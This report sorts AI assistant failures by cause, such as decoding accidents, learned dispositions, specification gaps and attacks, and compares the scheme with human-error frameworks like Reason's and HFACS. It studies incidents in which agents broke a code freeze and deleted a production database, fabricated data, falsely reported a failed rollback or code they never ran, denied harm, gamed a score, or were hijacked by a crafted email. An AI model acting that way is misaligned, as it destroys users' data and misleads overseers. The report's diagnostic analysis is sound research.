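# Telling Glitches from Misalignment: Classifying the Failures of AI Assistants by Cause

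## Glitches, misalignment and the other causes of assistant failures

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. An AI agent is an assistant that also acts, such as by running commands on a computer or sending mail. Both are built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever passage it receives. In this report, a failure is an output or action that departs from what the developer or the user intended. Failures that look alike can have different causes, such as an unlucky random choice of words, a bad tendency acquired in training, a gap in the instructions, or text written by an attacker. How reliably anyone can tell these causes apart is unsettled, and a widely reported accident in July 2025 illustrates the difficulty.

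### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in plain language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. After nine days, by SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. When he questioned the agent, Fortune (2025) reported, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries". It also told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked.

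The natural reading is that a bad disposition led the agent to break an order and then lie. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) even gives a motive, which is that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. Some of the chronology supports a standing tendency, since one unlucky draw of words does not explain trouble that recurs over several days. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a stored copy of a report from The Register, records that Lemkin complained of fake data and fake reports before he found the deletion, and that the agent broke a freeze again on 20 July.

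Bad circumstances, however, also recur. At the time, Replit used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and according to SaaStr's account, the platform could not enforce a freeze. The order existed only as text in a conversation. The false statement about the rollback may also have been an error of ignorance, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. But an agent that invents an answer when it lacks information may have a different bad disposition.

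There is some doubt even about which instruction the agent broke. Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". SaaStr's account links the warnings to unauthorised code changes, but The Register quotes the remark straight after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people. If the warnings were about invented data, they have little bearing on the deletion.

The agent's confession does not help much in identifying the cause. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin's question already stated that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. A model composes its answer to such a question afterwards by plausibly continuing the conversation, so the answer may not describe what produced the command. Agents can also omit or deny harm they caused. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported accidents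 as offline tests and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct losses for insurers, lists records that would be better evidence in this case: retained prompts, execution traces, database operations and human approvals. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV, but the press accounts rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots and on Masad's short replies.

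Without the missing logs, Wang and colleagues turned to an experiment. They built a small repository under a code freeze in which the software tests used the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check a bug fix would wipe the 1,206 records. The control differed only in that its tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. A shared database is therefore enough to produce such a deletion without malice or an attacker. The experiment does not establish whether this happened in July 2025, because it used different models from those The Stack named (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) and the researchers had to guess at the task.

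### How an assistant produces its output

Each possible cause enters at a different stage in producing an assistant's output. The first stage is pretraining, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A pretrained model can continue any kind of text, including text written by careless programmers and liars.

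Further training turns the model into an assistant. People or other models grade its answers, or a program checks whether it completed a task, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded outputs more likely. The grade is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a fabricated test report gets the same grade as a true one, training reinforces fabrication along with honest work.

Once the model is in use, people steer it mainly through written instructions. These are the developer's general rules, a system prompt from the company that builds a product on the model, and the user's request. The model receives the system prompt, the request and the conversation so far as one long text, called its context, though it may have learned the developer's rules in training instead. A fact that is neither in the context nor in the weights, such as which of two databases is live, cannot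 affect the output.

The model then computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. Small risks add up in long tasks. If every step of an agent's work had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a destructive command, the chance of at least one such command in a hundred steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

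Tools let the model's text trigger actions. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, a surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Serving software spreads the model over many chips and handles many requests at once. A bug in this software can distort the model's scores even if its weights are sound.

### Six causes and their remedies

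A decoding accident is a failure caused by an unlucky random draw as the model samples its output, rather than by a lasting tendency. For example, an assistant might copy a folder's name correctly in 999 runs but sample a wrong word in one other run and delete the wrong folder.

A learned disposition is a lasting tendency, acquired in training, to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to alter the tests whenever it cannot repair the code. A disposition to pursue or favour outcomes that the developer or user did not intend, as in this example, counts as misalignment. A tendency towards British spelling is also a learned disposition, but it would not usually be called misalignment.

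Some failures come from the instructions or information an agent was given. A specification gap is a case that the instructions, rules or training objective left out, left ambiguous or got wrong. A similar failure happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, a site with years of course data. A coding agent working from an outdated record of what existed ran a command that tears down servers, which also destroyed the production database. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation without correct information about what existed and what was safe to delete.

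Adversarial induction is a failure caused by input that someone designed to produce it. In EchoLeak, a well-known example, researchers demonstrated in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send data out of a company without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, codes EchoLeak as a demonstration because no one documented harm to a customer.

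The division of failures into accident, disposition, gap and attack is useful but omits two causes, infrastructure faults and capability errors. An infrastructure fault is a bug in the software or hardware that runs the model, such as a miscompiled routine that puts characters from another alphabet into an English answer. "Glitch" is a loose term for either an infrastructure fault or a decoding accident. A capability error is a failure caused by a lack of knowledge or skill rather than a wrong aim, as when an agent runs tests without realizing that they will empty a database table.

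The label matters because each cause suggests its own remedy.

| Cause | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Decoding accident | Rerun the request |
| Infrastructure fault | Repair the server |
| Learned disposition | Retrain the model |
| Specification gap | Rewrite the instructions |
| Adversarial induction | Block the input |
| Capability error | Supply the missing knowledge or skill, or withhold the task |

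A wrong diagnosis can cause further harm. A developer who retrains a model because of a server bug changes a model that was working and leaves the bug in place. A user who reruns a request until the answer looks right will avoid a chance decoding error, but may also overlook the only visible sign of a misaligned disposition.

A decoding accident differs from a disposition in degree, because every draw comes from probabilities set by training. The difference is how likely the failure was in that context. To test this, Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again with nothing changed. They called the step a rare slip if harm recurred in fewer than three of five repeats and in none of three more. Only 14 sessions qualified. The sessions came from tasks built around a known hazard, so this share is weak evidence about assistant failures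 in general, and another threshold would have given another count. In the rebuilt Replit case, chance decided the outcome of each run, but an event with a probability of about one half is hardly an accident. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs, measures the same difference of degree.

### What a classification has to achieve

People have long sorted failures by cause, for example by dividing human errors into slips, mistakes and violations. The standards for a good classification are the same for AI. Every failure should fit exactly one category, and coders working separately should assign the same labels. The available evidence should be enough to support each label, and the label should point to a remedy.

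Mutually exclusive categories are hard to create. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, objected to an older tree of computer misuse techniques because a single misuse could fall under several branches, which made it "a system of descriptors rather than a taxonomy". Their own scheme has a similar problem, since they tag the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 as both accidental and malicious. Kumar and colleagues openly accept the overlap. They map their records to a standard list of ten agent security risks and assign an average of 2.14 codes to each record within the list's scope.

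One solution is a rule for choosing between causes when a failure fits more than one. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. Their list of root causes includes both "wrong target", for actions on the wrong database, and "instruction disregard", for breaking a rule such as a code freeze, and the Replit deletion fits both. The six causes defined above will need such rules too. Wang and colleagues mention an assistant that was told only to suggest which emails to delete. The user's instructions had no gap until the software compressed the assistant's context to save space and lost that one. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

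Which failures a scheme covers depends on how it defines its categories. Scott and Yampolskiy grade the human agency behind a failure as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. Every failure fits somewhere on that scale, but a decoding accident and a misaligned disposition that nobody foresaw would fall in the same category. The six causes have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the model and its inputs and have no obvious place for some failures. Replit's shared database, for example, was a weakness in the agent's environment rather than a bug in the software that ran the model or, strictly, a gap in anyone's instructions.

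For agreement between coders the usual measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into glitch and misalignment:

| | Second coder: glitch | Second coder: misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: glitch | 85 | 5 |
| First coder: misalignment | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 incidents, which sounds excellent. But each of them uses the label "glitch" 90 times in 100. If both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on glitch in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and on misalignment in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, 82 per cent in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

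κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The kappa of 0.44 is modest because most of the 90 per cent agreement was on incidents where neither coder saw misalignment. At least one coder saw it in 15 incidents, and both saw it in only five. If each coder had seen misalignment in half the incidents, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

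Correcting for chance agreement makes a difference with real data. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels. It matched those labels on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents (92 per cent), for a kappa of 0.68. It matched on the root cause in only 55 (76 per cent), but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.70. Sixty-two of the incidents had no attacker, so much of the agreement on that question could be expected by chance. The check was not wholly independent, because the same model had earlier settled disputes between the two AI labellers who coded the catalogue. Those two reached kappas between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the question. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no such figure for their registry, because their second reviewer could see the first coder's labels.

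Two coders can agree on a wrong label if they both read the same mistaken story. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could open, they had to correct 76. Two records conflicted outright with their sources. One of these involved a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

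The outcome of a failure is much easier to establish than its cause, so a label should claim no more than the evidence supports. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) discusses the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions alongside one at PocketOS in April 2026. The PocketOS agent encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The label "agent deletes database" fits all three events but doesn't explain why any of them happened. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, writes that investigators can establish that an agent acted, but perhaps not who authorised the action, which policy applied or what the agent's reasoning was. In a small pilot with one sample trace from each of six vendors' systems, the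 reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the choice of system. That is a problem for any scheme that depends on distinguishing a wrong aim from an honest error.

Scott and Yampolskiy wanted classification to simplify the choice of response. Replit's response shows that a remedy can sometimes work without the failure being classified first. The company separated the two databases, and its documentation now tells users that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". This barrier works equally well whether the cause is an unlucky draw, a disposition to ignore orders or ignorance. It does not prevent invented records or false statements. To address the false statement about the rollback, Replit gave the agent access to the internal documentation. That is the right remedy if the agent lacked information, but probably a poor one if training had taught it to make things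 up.

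## How human-error schemes work and whether they fit AI

Replit's agent may have lacked information or may have learned to invent it, and psychologists draw similar distinctions when they study human error. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may have misread the label, never learned the right dose, or skipped a check to save time. Researchers have built schemes to separate such cases since the 1970s, and these provide terms for describing the failures of AI assistants. But the schemes describe people, who have plans and can usually give some account of them.

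### Slips, mistakes and levels of control

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and explained them with a model of skilled action. In this model, an intention such as "drive home" activates a schema, an organised unit of knowledge, which then activates lower-level schemas for steering, braking and turning. Each lower-level schema fires when the surroundings match its trigger conditions closely enough. The driver has to pay attention only at critical points.

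In this model, a slip can start at three points. The person may misread the situation or specify the intention too loosely. The wrong schema may become active, or the right one may fade. An active schema may also be triggered at the wrong moment or not at all. Norman gives the example of a detour to the fish shop that follows almost the same route as his way home. If the schema for the detour is too weak when he reaches the turn, the stronger habit takes over and he goes home without buying fish.

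Norman's scheme leaves out bad decisions and faulty goals, which later writers call mistakes. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of error research for people who study spreadsheets, describes a mistake as an error in the intention, and a slip or lapse as an error in carrying out a correct intention.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who studied people who run industrial plants, distinguished three levels of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. When no rule fits, the person turns to knowledge-based behaviour, setting an explicit goal and working out a plan from a mental model of the system. People find it hard to give up looking for a rule. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island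 nuclear plant, one operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew was still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

The British psychologist James Reason combined these ideas in his 1990 Generic Error-Modelling System. In this system, slips occur at the skill level, and mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based (summarised in Bolton 2017, *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*). *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason 2008) gives medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's dose has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls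 for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

### Violations, latent conditions and HFACS

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded Reason that errors alone could not explain accidents. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells his account. A slip at the start of an experiment left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise the power to the planned level but deliberately carried on, in serious breach of safe operating procedures. They did not fully understand the reactor's physics and were determined to finish testing a generator meant as a safety device. Reason calls a deliberate departure from a rule a violation. Most of the motives he gives are mundane, such as saving effort or getting round a rule that makes the job impractical.

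*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures, which have an immediate effect, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something local triggers them. This report calls latent failures "latent conditions". Designers, managers and maintenance staff produce most of them, rather than the people at the controls. The paper cites a 1985 analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of the root causes. Of those problems, 43 per cent were deficient procedures or documentation and only 16 per cent were failures to follow procedures.

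Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's account into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a coding scheme that began in American military aviation. Each of its four levels has a rough counterpart in the Replit case.

| HFACS level | Example from aviation | Possible counterpart at Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot misreads an instrument or breaks a rule | The agent issues the destructive command |
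| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue or poor visibility | Development and live data share one database, and the freeze is only text |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor leaves a known problem uncorrected | The agent keeps its access after Lemkin has complained of fake data |
| Organisational influences | A company underfunds training | Replit offers the agent to customers before separating the databases |

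Only the top row covers what the agent did, and it includes both errors and violations. An airline normally employs and supervises its own pilots, but Replit built its product on a model trained by another firm, and HFACS has no obvious place for that firm. Whether coders can apply the scheme consistently is a separate question. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has also objected that sorting errors does not explain them.

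### The form of an error and its cause

Erik Hollnagel, another researcher on human error, borrowed two terms from genetics to distinguish an error's visible form (its phenotype) from its cause (its genotype). Bolton lists Hollnagel's nine simplest phenotypes, which include omitting an action, repeating one, starting too early and performing an action that was not in the plan (an "intrusion"). These combine into more complex phenotypes, such as reversing two adjacent steps. An observer who has the plan can identify any of them without knowing anything about the person's mind, so engineers use phenotypes in software that monitors operators for errors. Reason's system classifies errors by genotype, and designers use it to find out what makes people err.

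No rule identifies an error's cause (its genotype) from its outward form (its phenotype). Reason's chapter shows this with omissions, which he expects to be the most common form of error. A person may leave a step out of the plan, forget the intention before acting on it, skip the step while acting, or fail to notice during a check that it is missing, and all four look the same from outside. The terms can also mislead, because Norman uses "capture" for errors in which a strong habit takes over from the intended action, while Hollnagel uses it in his list for any error in which part of another sequence appears in the wrong place, whatever the reason.

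"Agent deletes database" describes a phenotype, the observable form of an error. More exactly, it describes an intrusion, because the plan during the freeze was to change nothing. Most of what the public knows about the Replit case concerns the phenotype, but the remedies in the previous section's table depend on the genotype, the underlying cause.

### Reason's questions applied to the Replit deletion

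Reason's chapter sorts errors by intention, using a short series of questions. The first is whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the action was involuntary and does not count as an error. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a fault in the serving software that garbled its output. Garbling is unlikely here because the agent's command was coherent enough to run, but a fault could still have distorted the scores more subtly.

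Reason asks whether an intended action went as planned. If it did not, he diagnoses a slip or a lapse. Suppose the agent was doing routine work and treated the database as a development copy. This is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the database was shared. Norman describes a close parallel in an experimental text editor that had one mode for entering text and another for commands. Anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, with no way to undo the damage. Norman classes such mode errors as slips, even though he says that the intention and its execution were sound and that the person had misread the situation. Under Reason's test, they are not slips, because the action went as planned.

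He then considers whether the planned action achieved its desired outcome. If the agent's aim was a working application, the deletion didn't achieve it and was a mistake. It was probably a rule-based mistake, in which someone applies a normally good rule without noticing signs that it doesn't fit the situation. But this classification assumes we know the agent's aim. If training had left the agent with a tendency to clear error messages regardless of the consequences, the deletion may have achieved the outcome the agent favoured.

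Reason's work on violations adds a fourth question, whether someone knowingly broke a rule. Lemkin had declared a freeze, but the agent could take it into account only if the order was still in its context when it chose the command, and the public record does not show whether it was. Even if it was, the agent may have taken "code freeze" to cover code but not data, in which case the wording was not clear enough. Finding a violation would not rule out a mistake, since Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both.

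So the same deletion is a slip under Norman's scheme and a mistake under Reason's, and perhaps a violation too. The size of the loss doesn't help in choosing between these labels. In his chapter, Reason warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a "false symmetry" between an error's causes and its effects, so they expect a monumental blunder behind a disaster. Similarly, people may conclude from the loss of a company's database that something was badly wrong with the agent, though the same command on a test database would have attracted no attention.

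### Where the match with AI holds and where it breaks

Each of the four human categories has an obvious but inexact counterpart in AI: slips correspond to decoding accidents, mistakes to capability errors, violations to misalignment, and latent conditions to specification gaps. The match between violations and misalignment is the weakest.

In both a slip and a decoding accident, a system that usually gets things right produces a wrong output on one occasion, and that output tends to be plausible. Norman once said "reputation" for "representation", two words that share a beginning, an ending and a part of speech. A language model's unlucky draws also tend to fit the sentence, because sampling favours high-probability tokens.

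But human slips are not random. Reason began studying error after he spooned cat food into a teapot, and he insists, in a passage that Darby quotes, that there was nothing random about it. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits, and the cat's howling had caught his attention at the critical moment. His definition of error excludes failures due to "some chance agency". A pedestrian struck by falling space debris fails to cross the road but has made no error. If the random draw counts as a chance agency, a decoding accident is more like the pedestrian's failure than Reason's slip.

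Lowering the temperature makes habitual errors more likely and almost eliminates decoding accidents. Suppose a model has only two possible actions, and the habitual but wrong one scores 2 points higher than the right one. By the formula in the previous section, the wrong action has a probability of 88 per cent at temperature 1 and 98 per cent at temperature 0.5. If the right action leads by 5 points, the wrong one has a probability of 0.7 per cent at temperature 1 and about 0.005 per cent at 0.5. Reason proposes in his chapter, as a general rule, that when something necessary for a correct action is missing, such as attention or knowledge, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. A language model with incomplete information may well do something similar. Such failures resemble slips but would recur on a rerun, so they belong with learned dispositions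 or specification gaps.

Mistakes correspond most closely to capability errors when they come from missing knowledge. The junior doctor who has never heard of the dose adjustment and the agent that does not know which database is live both need information. Rule-based mistakes are harder to classify. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box had acquired the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them, though nothing suggests that the technician wanted anything other than a working signal. A coding agent with a similar habit would have a learned disposition, and retraining might be a better remedy than more information.

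Reason judges an action against the goal of the person who acts, while this report judges a failure against what the developer or user intended. An agent that skilfully achieves a goal nobody gave it has failed by this report's definition but has made no error in Reason's sense. Norman's scheme does not cover this case either, because it takes goals as given. The categories of slips and mistakes therefore don't fit the failure that worries AI developers most.

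The category of violations does not capture misalignment. People who break rules often share their organisation's goals, as the operators at Chernobyl did, and an AI agent that ignores a code freeze to fix a bug for its user may be similar. An assistant can also be misaligned without breaking a rule. For example, one that flatters users because flattery earned high grades in training may not violate any of its instructions. Misalignment is also a lasting tendency, so a violation, as a single act, can suggest it but not establish it.

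Reason's account of why people commit violations is more useful than the category. As Darby reports it, people break rules because the benefit is immediate, while the bad consequences are remote and rarely happen. Training can create the same imbalance. If graders reward finished tasks and rarely notice broken restrictions, training will favour models that break them. Reason doubts that harsher punishment helps and prefers procedures that people can follow while doing the job. For an AI agent, this would mean training tasks that it can complete without breaking the rules.

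A specification gap is one of many kinds of latent condition. In the nuclear figures above, deficient procedures, the closest category to a specification gap, accounted for about 22 per cent of root causes, and design deficiencies for 33 per cent. Replit's shared database was a design deficiency. A learned disposition also fits Reason's 1990 definition, since it is present long before the accident and takes effect only in certain circumstances. His category therefore combines causes that need different remedies. Ezell and colleagues have proposed a framework designed for AI agents that separates system, contextual and cognitive factors.

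### Intention without reliable testimony

Telling slips, mistakes and violations apart takes evidence about what the person had in mind. Norman's collection included only slips recorded immediately, if possible with a note of what the person had been thinking. Without such notes, he often could not explain a particular error, such as why a speaker who meant "coin" said "pencil". Panko makes a similar point about Rasmussen's levels. An analyst normally can't tell from the finished work alone whether its author applied a rule or reasoned from general knowledge, and has to hear the person think aloud.

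Human testimony has limits too. According to Rasmussen, people can report the rules they use but not how they control skilled actions or what information they rely on. Investigators of human error therefore have a rough idea of which reports to trust, but no comparable guide exists for language models. The reasoning a model writes before acting looks like a person thinking aloud, and its later explanation looks like testimony, but training shaped both, and either may leave out what determined the action. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), a catalogue of AI disorders, lists misleading reports of a model's own reasoning as a separate disorder. Its example is a report that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed justifications for code it falsely claimed to have run. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish how often such accounts are false.

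One reply is that behaviour can define intention, so testimony isn't needed. Rasmussen cites a classic paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, which defined behaviour as purposeful if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A homing missile meets this definition, unlike a thrown stone. Investigators could test an agent in a similar way by blocking the destructive command and seeing whether the agent looks for another way to delete the data. They could also label the database as live, or remove the freeze, and see whether anything changes. An agent that stops when it sees the label was probably confused about the target, while one that carries on has a tendency to disregard the danger, whatever it says about itself.

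The control sessions in Wang and colleagues' rebuilt Replit case amount to one such test. The software tests in those sessions ran on a temporary database, so an agent that aimed to destroy the production records would have had to find another way, and none did. This is good evidence against a destructive aim in the models they used, but it does not show whether an agent failed to foresee the damage or foresaw it and went ahead. To find out, the investigators would have to tell the agent that the tests write to the live database and see whether it still runs them.

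Rasmussen thought the definition too narrow, because behaviour can serve a purpose without any correction along the way if earlier success selected it. People often follow a familiar rule with no explicit goal in mind, simply because the rule has survived. Training selects behaviour in much the same way. An agent may run the tests after every change because doing so raised its grades in training, and it may keep running them when they are harmful. A behavioural test would reveal a rigid habit, and any purpose would lie in the agent's training history. Changing the conditions is therefore a good way to find out what an agent tends to do and how flexibly. It is harder to establish whether the tendency amounts to an aim, but a developer deciding whether to retrain the model may not need to know.

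### One failure with several causes

The human categories fit AI badly partly because a single AI failure can have several causes at once. Reason's 1990 article argues that disasters in complex systems come from several causes acting together, each necessary but not sufficient alone. The main AI causes can combine in the same way, because each explains a different aspect of the same event.

| Cause | Question about the failure | Kind of cause |
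|---|---|---|
| Decoding accident | What happened at the moment of choice? | Immediate mechanism |
| Learned disposition | What was the model already inclined to do? | Standing property |
| Specification gap | What had people left unsettled beforehand? | Upstream cause |
| Adversarial induction | What set the failure off? | Trigger |

An AI assistant might read a company's mail under instructions that do not say how to treat requests inside incoming messages. Training has left it with a slight tendency to obey such requests, and it complies about 2 times in 100. An attacker sends a message asking for a confidential file, and this time the assistant happens to comply. The leak required both the attacker's request and the tendency to obey it. A clear instruction might have prevented it, and generating the response again very probably would have. A coder who has to choose a single label must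 leave out three of these four causes.

Causes compete only when they answer the same question. An infrastructure fault competes with a decoding accident because both explain what went wrong as the model produced its output. A capability error competes with misalignment because both describe what the model was like beforehand. Two coders who label the leak "decoding accident" and "attack" are answering different questions, so they have no factual disagreement. They would disagree if one said that the model did not recognise the request as suspicious and the other said that it recognised this and did not care, and more evidence could show which of them is right.

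Some causes deserve more weight than others. If the assistant had complied in 98 cases out of 100, the random draw would still have been technically necessary, but nobody would call the leak bad luck. Specification gaps are easy to find in hindsight, because after almost any failure someone can write an instruction that would have prevented it. Reason saw the same danger in his own theory, which compared latent failures to germs that a body carries before it falls ill. He admitted that the terms were still "unacceptably vague" and said that the comparison would fail if investigators could identify the germs only in hindsight. By the same standard, a specification gap should count as a cause only if a careful reader of the instructions could have noticed it before the failure.

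Reason also offers a way to choose among remedies when several causes are present. An organisation can't foresee every local trigger, but it can look for its existing weaknesses, and removing one prevents a whole class of accidents. For the mail assistant, that favours retraining the model or clarifying its instructions over blocking one attacker's address. The advice is sound, but comparing attackers to local triggers understates the danger they pose. Reason's triggers include an unusually high tide and a cold night before a launch, which occurred by chance. An attacker can keep trying new messages until one works, so a low failure rate, such as obeying two requests in 100, protects much less against attackers than against accidents.

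### Psychiatry as a rival model

Human-error schemes trace a single event to its causes, whereas psychiatry describes lasting patterns in an individual, which makes it a more natural model for learned dispositions. Watson and Hessami used it to catalogue 32 AI dysfunctions in seven groups. The groups range from failures of knowledge, such as "Synthetic Confabulation" (plausible falsehoods), to failures of value, such as "Übermenschal Ascendancy", in which an AI discards human constraints altogether. Watson and Hessami present the psychiatric language as an analogy and do not claim that AI systems are conscious or suffer.

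The paper says its catalogue sorts failures by symptom, or "emergent behavioral phenotype" (Hollnagel also used the word "phenotype"), whereas classifications of attacks sort them by cause. A hidden Trojan in a model and a user's role-play prompt could therefore both lead to a diagnosis of "Personality Inversion", in which a helpful assistant takes on a malicious character, even though they would need different repairs.

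The catalogue does not keep to this principle. To qualify, a disorder must have a "plausible, distinct, AI-specific etiology", or cause, and the authors separated two disorders because one comes from imitating training data and the other from an emergent persona. They also exclude isolated errors and simple bugs. Yet their table gives "implementation bug" as the origin of "Cross-Session Context Shunting", in which one user's data leaks to another, and they illustrate a different syndrome with the gibberish that ChatGPT produced in 2024 after a bug. This report classifies both examples as infrastructure faults.

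Watson and Hessami tested whether people could apply the labels consistently. Twelve volunteers read 20 short case descriptions and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average they agreed with the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time, and one pair of self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70. The percentage is inflated because the volunteers' own answers determined which one was most popular. Twelve people choosing at random among three options would average about 48 per cent. The volunteers still did much better than that, but some descriptions gave the answer away. One ended with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its options was "Falsified Introspection (Lies about its own reasoning process)".

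The test therefore measured whether people could match a description to a symptom, not whether they would find the right cause. In at least one case, the options did not include the right cause. A boat-racing program had learned to circle three buoys indefinitely because this scored more points than finishing the course. The volunteers could choose between excessive niceness, the invention of new goals and the systematic pursuit of the opposite of its goals. The program had pursued the score it was given, so the right cause was a specification gap left by the people who wrote the scoring.

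In the Replit case, the catalogue's label for the invented records would be "Synthetic Confabulation", and the talk of panic might be "Falsified Introspection". The deletion would be "Tool–Interface Decontextualization" if the agent had lost track of which database it was using. Watson and Hessami expect such overlaps and call them comorbidity. Their definition also requires a persistent pattern. The invented data recurred over several days and might qualify, but a single deletion would not, unless someone showed that the agent tends to repeat it.

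## How well error classification has worked in accident investigation

Watson and Hessami's volunteers only had to match short descriptions to a handful of labels. HFACS, the four-level scheme built on Reason's theory, has been tested for much longer. Investigators and researchers have used it to code thousands of real accidents, and several studies have checked whether different coders reach the same result. Coders agree fairly well on the broad level at which something went wrong, but much less on what kind of error a person made, which is the judgement closest to the one AI failures require. There is little evidence that the coding has prevented accidents.

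HFACS was better than what it replaced. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2002), a set of slides by the scheme's two developers, lists labels typical of older accident data, including "Airspeed Not Maintained", "Flare Improper" and "Someone Goofed". Most of these labels describe what happened, and no theory of error connects them.

### Agreement among trained coders

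Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) give the most favourable summary in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS). They reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher where coders had more training and where users had altered the original scheme less. Two of the three reviewers developed HFACS, so their conclusion needs checking against individual studies.

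The most thorough study in the scheme's favour, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), also has both of the scheme's developers among its authors. The participants were 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day HFACS courses. Straight after the training, each classified 95 causal factors from real accidents in several industries, five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. The full results are in the dissertation behind the paper, which has the same title (Ergai, 2013). Ergai measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of coders. By Krippendorff's standard, an alpha of 0.80 or more indicates reliable data, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

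Alpha was 0.79 for choosing the right level of the scheme and 0.67 for choosing the category. The categories themselves varied widely.

| HFACS category | What it covers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | Weather, light or noise | 0.82 |
| Failed to correct a known problem | A supervisor leaves a known hazard alone | 0.82 |
| Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking that management condones | 0.76 |
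| Exceptional violation | Isolated rule-breaking that management does not condone | 0.63 |
| Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique | 0.56 |
| Inadequate supervision | A supervisor provides too little training or guidance | 0.51 |
| Decision error | A wrong choice or plan | 0.46 |

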